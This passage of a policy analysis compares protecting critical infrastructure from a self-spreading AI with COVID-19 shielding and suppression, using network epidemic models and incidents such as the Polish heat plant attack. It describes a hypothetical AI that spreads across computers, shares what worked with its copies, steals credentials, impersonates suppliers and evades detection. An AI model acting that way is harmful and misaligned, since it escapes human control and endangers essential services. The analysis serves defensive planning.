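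A single breach also does not always interrupt service. The Polish heat plant lost its turbine, but its operators responded quickly and no customer lost heat or electricity. If operators keep key systems separate and can restore each one quickly, harm adds up system by system, much as deaths do. The assumption of low leakage is then about as demanding as it was for COVID-19. That assumption is much harder to meet where key systems are closely linked or where one failure could do irreversible harm.

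The US cybersecurity agency CISA advises operators to assume that in a conflict attackers "will have some access" to their control networks, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Sweden's Coronavirus Commission similarly said that general measures should allow for the possibility that protection of older people would fail.

Averages are especially misleading for key systems because attackers can search for gaps. A virus reaches a care home when an infected person happens to walk in, and new variants can get around immunity only through chance mutations that happen to spread well. The attackers in Poland tried several usernames on the heat plant's firewall, failed, and tried again three days later. They also scanned the plant's network on a Sunday and connected to three of its controllers on Christmas Day. A capable AI could search the same way at many sites at once and tell its other copies what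 had worked. A plant with 50 well-guarded connections and one forgotten controller might have very low average leakage, but an attacker searching for gaps would use the forgotten controller.

### Tolerating harm outside the protected group

Focused protection assumed that infection would do little harm to people at low risk. In Smith and colleagues' model, however, an unrestricted epidemic overwhelmed hospitals even with perfect shielding. Protecting only key systems similarly assumes that the AI would do little harm on ordinary computers, because the government would no longer be trying to keep it out of them.

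This assumption is easier to meet for an AI with limited abilities than it was for COVID-19. Losing control of a cheap television box causes its owner some expense and inconvenience, while an infection could kill a healthy 40-year-old. But the CrowdStrike outage shows how many services depend on ordinary Windows computers. A hospital whose generators and ventilators still work may have to postpone operations if it cannot open patient records. The government could add those computers to its list, but a longer list is harder to protect, just as shielding 40 percent of a population is harder than shielding 7 percent.

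A more capable AI could do much more harm outside the key systems. Researchers could estimate COVID-19's fatality rate from early outbreaks, and infected people were not trying to get the virus into care homes. A spreading AI, however, could use captured computers to steal money and passwords, impersonate suppliers, and attack the key systems. It could also become more capable if someone gave it a better model. Damage that seemed tolerable in the first month might therefore be a poor guide to the damage a year later.

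### Whether the spread limits itself

The Declaration relied on infections among low-risk people to end the danger, but the resulting immunity did not durably prevent reinfection. An infected computer gains no immunity unless someone repairs the flaw that let the AI in, and until then the AI may use its computing power to attack other machines. The AI could eventually run out of new machines able to run it, but it would keep the ones it had.

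The nearest counterpart to immunity is patching, or installing an update that repairs a flaw. How much patching it takes to stop an outbreak depends on how computers are connected. The physicists Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied this in the early 2000s with a simple model in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*. An infected computer infects its neighbors at one fixed rate and is cleaned at another, after which it can catch the virus again. The spreading rate, λ, is the first rate divided by the second.

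If all computers have about the same number of connections, written ⟨k⟩, the virus dies out unless λ is above a threshold:

Threshold = 1/⟨k⟩

With six connections each, the threshold is about 0.17. It has the same role as an R of 1 in an epidemic. But many real networks have a few hubs with an enormous number of connections, while most computers have only a few. Physicists call a network "scale-free" if this inequality follows a particular mathematical pattern, a power law. For unequal networks the formula becomes:

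Threshold = ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩

Here ⟨k²⟩ is the average of the squares of the numbers of connections, so the hubs account for most of it. In a network where 990 computers have 4 connections each and 10 have 400, the average number of connections is about 8. If every computer had 8 connections, the threshold would be about 0.125, but in this network the formula gives 0.005. A virus could persist here while spreading only one twenty-fifth as fast as it would need to in the uniform network, because hubs are more likely to catch it and to pass it on.

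In an infinitely large scale-free network, the threshold falls to zero, and even a virus that spreads very slowly can persist. Real networks are finite, and *Epidemic dynamics on complex networks* credits May and Lloyd with first pointing out that the threshold in finite networks is above zero. The threshold falls slowly as a network grows. In Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's standard example, going from 10,000 computers to a million lowers it by roughly a third.

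Reassuringly, a slow-spreading virus in the model also persists in very few computers. In the standard example, about 7 percent of computers are infected when λ is 0.1, but only about 0.25 percent when λ is 0.05. This matched what Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani saw in records of 814 real viruses from 1996 to 2000, where the viruses that spread stayed at low levels but lasted a long time. Many strains disappeared within two months, while the rest had typical lifetimes of 6 to 14 months, depending on the type. Antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks of the first report, so the viruses lasted mostly because people didn't use it.

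### Patching the best-connected computers

In a second paper, *Immunization of complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani asked how many computers had to be immune to end an outbreak. With a λ of 0.25, immunizing 38.5 percent of computers at random was enough in a network where every computer had about six connections. The formula for this share, 1 − threshold/λ, has the same form as the herd immunity threshold, 1 − 1/R0.

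In the scale-free network, the virus kept circulating at every level of random immunization the researchers tried. According to their theory, practically every computer in a very large network would have to be immune to stop it. Immunizing the best-connected computers first ended the outbreak once about 16 percent were immune. They found the same contrast on a 6,313-point map of part of the real internet. Immunizing a random quarter of the points reduced infections by less than half, while immunizing a small number of the best-connected ones stopped the virus from persisting.

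These results support targeting, but not protecting key systems in particular. The computers to patch first are the ones that spread the virus most, which may not be the ones whose failure would do the most harm. The failure of a dam's control system could do great harm, but the system has few connections, while a company that distributes software updates has millions. Patching that company's servers is a form of suppression because it reduces the spread for everyone. The COVID-19 equivalent would have been vaccinating people with many contacts, such as bartenders, before people in care homes.

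It is also uncertain how well the model would describe a spreading AI. The viruses of the 1990s traveled mostly along existing contacts, such as email between colleagues. A program that scans internet addresses can try any machine it can reach, so how many usual contacts a computer has matters less. In the network where everyone had similar numbers of connections, targeted immunization worked no better than random. Patching also gives only partial immunity against a program like Guan and colleagues' worm, which can look for another flaw.

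Some flaws take years to repair. In testimony published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2025), the journalist Kim Zetter described a weakness in the radio signals that control train brakes. The railroad industry agreed to replace the system only after a researcher and CISA threatened to publicize the flaw, and replacement will not happen before 2027. An attacker must be within radio range of a train, so an AI could not exploit the flaw over the internet alone. But old equipment with similar problems would stay vulnerable long after an AI began to spread. The Declaration's assumption that spread would itself bring safety is therefore much harder to meet for AI, and may be false.

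### Finding an exit at a lower cost than suppression

Focused protection was supposed to last three to six months, until the population reached herd immunity. In practice, vaccines gave vulnerable people a safer way out of isolation. Nobody has a similar estimate of how long key systems would need protection from a spreading AI. Defenders might learn to find flaws faster than the AI could, or to recognize and remove its copies reliably, but the AI might improve at the same time.

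Current plans assume a temporary emergency. The Australian Signals Directorate's original *CI Fortify* advice (2025) asks operators to be able to isolate vital systems for three months while keeping critical services running. CISA's version gives the period as "weeks to months". Isolation also becomes less safe over time. The 2026 guidance warns that isolated systems miss updates and that staff have to carry data in on removable media, such as USB sticks. The machines that check those sticks for malicious software may also be out of date.

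Key systems could still manage without an exit for longer than people could. Several years of isolation might take up much of an 80-year-old's remaining life, but a water utility with enough staff and equipment could keep its pumps off outside networks permanently. Such systems might not need an exit. Staying disconnected would be much harder for airlines, banks and other services that need constant communication.

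No source has compared the full cost of permanent protection with the cost of suppressing a spreading AI. Isolation interrupts automatic communication between utilities and forces staff to do some tasks by hand. The Australian Signals Directorate expects operators in a crisis to compete for the same repair companies, fuel and chemicals, so a plan that works for one utility may fail when all of them need the same help at once. Government support may also fall short, as critics said it did for shielding. CISA had begun testing whether operators could work in isolation, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that layoffs, retirements and forced relocations had badly reduced staff at the regional offices responsible for much of that work.

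Suppression would probably be easier than protection while an AI was still on its developer's computers, since only one organization would have to act. Once the AI had infected millions of household devices, protection might be easier. The comparison therefore depends on timing much more than it did for COVID-19, which was already widespread when the Declaration appeared.

### Advantages of protecting machines

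Machines do not suffer from isolation as people do. Shielding separated people from their families, and some could not afford it. *Comparison of COVID-19 outcomes among shielded and non-shielded populations* notes that shielding cost more for people who were self-employed or could not work from home, and that compliance was worse in poorer households. A disconnected server does not lose wages or have an incentive to break the rules. Its operators and customers bear the burden, and a government can compensate them.

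Operators can also disconnect machines in stages. The 2026 *CI Fortify* guidance describes an imaginary electricity company that first turns off remote access for people working from home, then cuts links to its office network, and finally isolates its most vital systems completely. The early steps cause fairly little disruption and are easy to reverse, so the company could take them in response to a weak warning. Older people could reduce their contacts in stages too, but even the first steps might mean missing a family visit.

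The greatest advantage is that operators can restore a machine from a copy. In the Polish heat plant, the attackers stopped several controllers and locked them with a password. The operators reset them to factory settings and loaded backups of their programs. Restoring systems quickly is like lowering a disease's fatality rate, because a breach does less harm if the system is working again within hours. But the attackers were still in the network when the repairs began, and the resets erased records that investigators needed. Backups also cannot reverse a flood or a missile launch.

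Central patching is another advantage, since one company can send a repair to millions of computers in minutes, while vaccination required an appointment for every person. But a faulty update can spread just as quickly, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. The company withdrew the update in little more than an hour, but many computers had already crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), about 99 percent of its Windows installations were back online ten days later, which was fast for millions of machines but a long time for an emergency service.

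### The assumptions behind suppression

Suppressing a spreading AI also depends on assumptions that may fail. To suppress COVID-19, health services had to find infections, and they had a test that could identify the virus even in people without symptoms. No equivalent test exists for every computer. The opening statement at a US House of Representatives hearing described Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking campaign against American dams, power plants and transportation. The campaign had gone on for at least several years, and the hackers avoided notice by imitating normal network activity.

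Poor records make the search harder. CISA could not complete its planned search at the infrastructure organization, partly because office computers were not sending their activity logs to the central monitoring system. The Polish heat plant first blamed its shutdown on maintenance contractors. CERT Polska suspected an attack only because it knew of others that day, and its investigation took more than three months (CERT Polska, 2026). A large AI model would be easier to notice than these hackers because it needs so much computing power, but a small one on a household device might not be. Protecting key systems therefore also requires detection, though on far fewer machines.

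Lasting cooperation is probably harder to secure than it was for COVID-19. New Zealand could eliminate the virus even though other countries did not, because it could quarantine everyone who arrived. A country cannot inspect all incoming data without disrupting the services it wants to save. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani thought that the best immunization of the internet would require a global organization, but did not know how one could work on an unplanned network. Large models are a partial exception, because relatively few companies own data centers that can run many copies of them.

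The case for suppression also depends on a remedy worth waiting for. By October 2020, several vaccines were in final trials, so people could estimate how long they would have to wait. Without a similar remedy in development, a long and burdensome effort to suppress an AI is harder to justify on those grounds. Removing every copy would also end the effort, but if the model were open-weight, someone could release it again.

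Waiting could still be worthwhile if operators used the time to improve isolation and recovery, which CISA believes can reduce the threat to infrastructure "within the next few years". Suppression could keep the number of attacks low while they did that work, much as it gave countries time to vaccinate older people in 2021. But Hong Kong's experience suggests that operators might not do the work while the danger seemed remote.

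| Assumption | COVID-19 evidence | AI case: evidence from computer systems | AI case: inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Protection** | | | |
| Governments can list whom or what to protect | Age predicted death well, but risk had no sharp cutoff | One supplier's faulty update disrupted hospitals and airlines | Harder, because dependencies are hidden and change |
| Separation is possible | Most higher-risk people lived in ordinary households, many with others | Attackers reached a heat plant through a private network | Easier for some power and water systems, harder for banks |
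| Leakage stays low | 20% leakage raised modeled deaths by more than 150% | CISA tells operators to expect some intruders | Much harder if one breach is enough |
| Harm outside is tolerable | Modeled hospitals were overwhelmed even with perfect shielding | A failure in under 1% of Windows machines caused wide disruption | Easier for a weak AI, harder for a capable one |
| Spread limits itself | Immunity did not durably prevent reinfection | Viruses persisted for months after remedies appeared | Much harder, and possibly false |
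| An exit exists | Vaccines reached most older people in rich countries by spring 2021 | Official plans cover isolation for weeks to months | No known date, but some systems could stay isolated |
| Protection costs less than suppression | Disputed, and dependent on the value given to lives and freedoms | No full comparison exists | Unknown, and dependent on how far the AI has spread |
| **Suppression** | | | |
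| Detection works | Tests could find infections without symptoms | Volt Typhoon was under way for years | Harder, especially for small models |
| Cooperation lasts | New Zealand eliminated the virus behind closed borders | Immunizing the internet would need a global organization | Harder, except perhaps for large models |
| A remedy is worth waiting for | Vaccines prevented millions of deaths | Isolation and recovery could improve within a few years | Less certain, because no remedy has a date |
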